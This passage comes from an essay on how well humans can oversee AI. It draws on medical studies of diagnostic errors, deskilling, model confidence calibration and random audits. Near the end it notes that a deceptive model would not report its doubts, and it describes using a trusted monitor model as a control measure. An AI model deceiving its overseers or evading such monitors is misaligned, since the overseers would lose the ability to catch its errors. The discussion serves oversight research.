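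Medicine's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because doctors often hear nothing about their errors and the experiments gave little evidence that feedback helps them recognise particular mistakes. On some tasks, people who oversee AI may even learn more than doctors do. A programmer can run an AI's code and see it fail within minutes, faster than almost any patient follow-up.

Working with AI may also weaken the skills that overseers need. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. If the effect is real, overseers' judgment could get worse over the years they rely on it.

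The students' results are perhaps the most worrying for oversight because the students were judging an AI's answer, while most of the evidence behind the third premise comes from doctors working alone. If using AI also weakens the link between confidence and accuracy, overseers' doubts could be even less informative than doctors' doubts about their own diagnoses. But the results come from one small trial with students and three cases, and nobody has shown the same effect in experienced physicians.

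### Or are they better off?

Overseers only have to judge an answer, which can be much easier than finding it. The readers who had missed mucormycosis recognised it once the model suggested it and explained which signs on the scan pointed to it. The students in Roemer's study were slightly more accurate (77.5%) than the model they used (71.6%), so at least some of them must have rejected its mistakes or improved on its answers.

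Some clinicians found it hard to judge the AI's answers. The kidney physicians failed to accept a correct suggestion in more than half of the cases where it would have corrected their mistake, and Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. But the physicians had already committed to an answer, and an overseer often won't have one to defend. That might make her more open to a correct answer from the AI, but she would also have less to compare a wrong one against.

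Overseers can also have more time and better tools than a doctor in a busy clinic. The students took 505 seconds per case with the model and 287 without it, and half of them asked it follow-up questions. A specific question can reveal an error that isn't apparent from the model's answer, as it did for the two students who asked about the age limit. But those two already believed in a different diagnosis, which gave them a reason to ask.

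Colleagues are a stronger safeguard, except on cases that mislead most readers. AI could make such cases more common by giving every reviewer the same persuasive explanation. Reviewers would probably do better if some of them formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

### Doubt that comes from the machine

A hospital or an AI company could also use a model's uncertainty to choose which images people check. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes image-reading programs that give no result for a particular disease when their calculated uncertainty passes a set limit. Handing these images to radiologists reduced the programs' classification errors by up to a third. This solves only part of the problem, because the remaining errors are ones where the program's uncertainty was fairly low, and the radiologists receive the images that are hardest to judge.

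Asking a language model how sure it is can be much less useful. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the stated certainty of three older models barely correlated with whether they were right (0.124 at most). Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its certainty 9 for 84%.

Other results are better. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude's confidence was associated with correct diagnoses. Its confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for Gemini, but Claude had the better Brier score. As with Dr B, a model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still help identify which answers to check.

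A model's reported uncertainty can help people catch its unintentional mistakes, but a deceptive model can't be expected to report doubt. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore used a separate, trusted model to look for suspicious work. Even a trusted model may miss the same errors as the people or system it is checking, particularly if it learned from similar data.

Overseers can also check some work that nobody doubts. In the example with 1,000 pieces of work, 13 errors remained among the 526 pieces that raised no concern. If the overseers thoroughly examined 100 of those 526 pieces, chosen at random, they would find two or three errors on average. Most of the 13 would remain, but several rounds of checks would show roughly how many errors the overseers were failing to suspect, provided that a thorough examination could reveal them.
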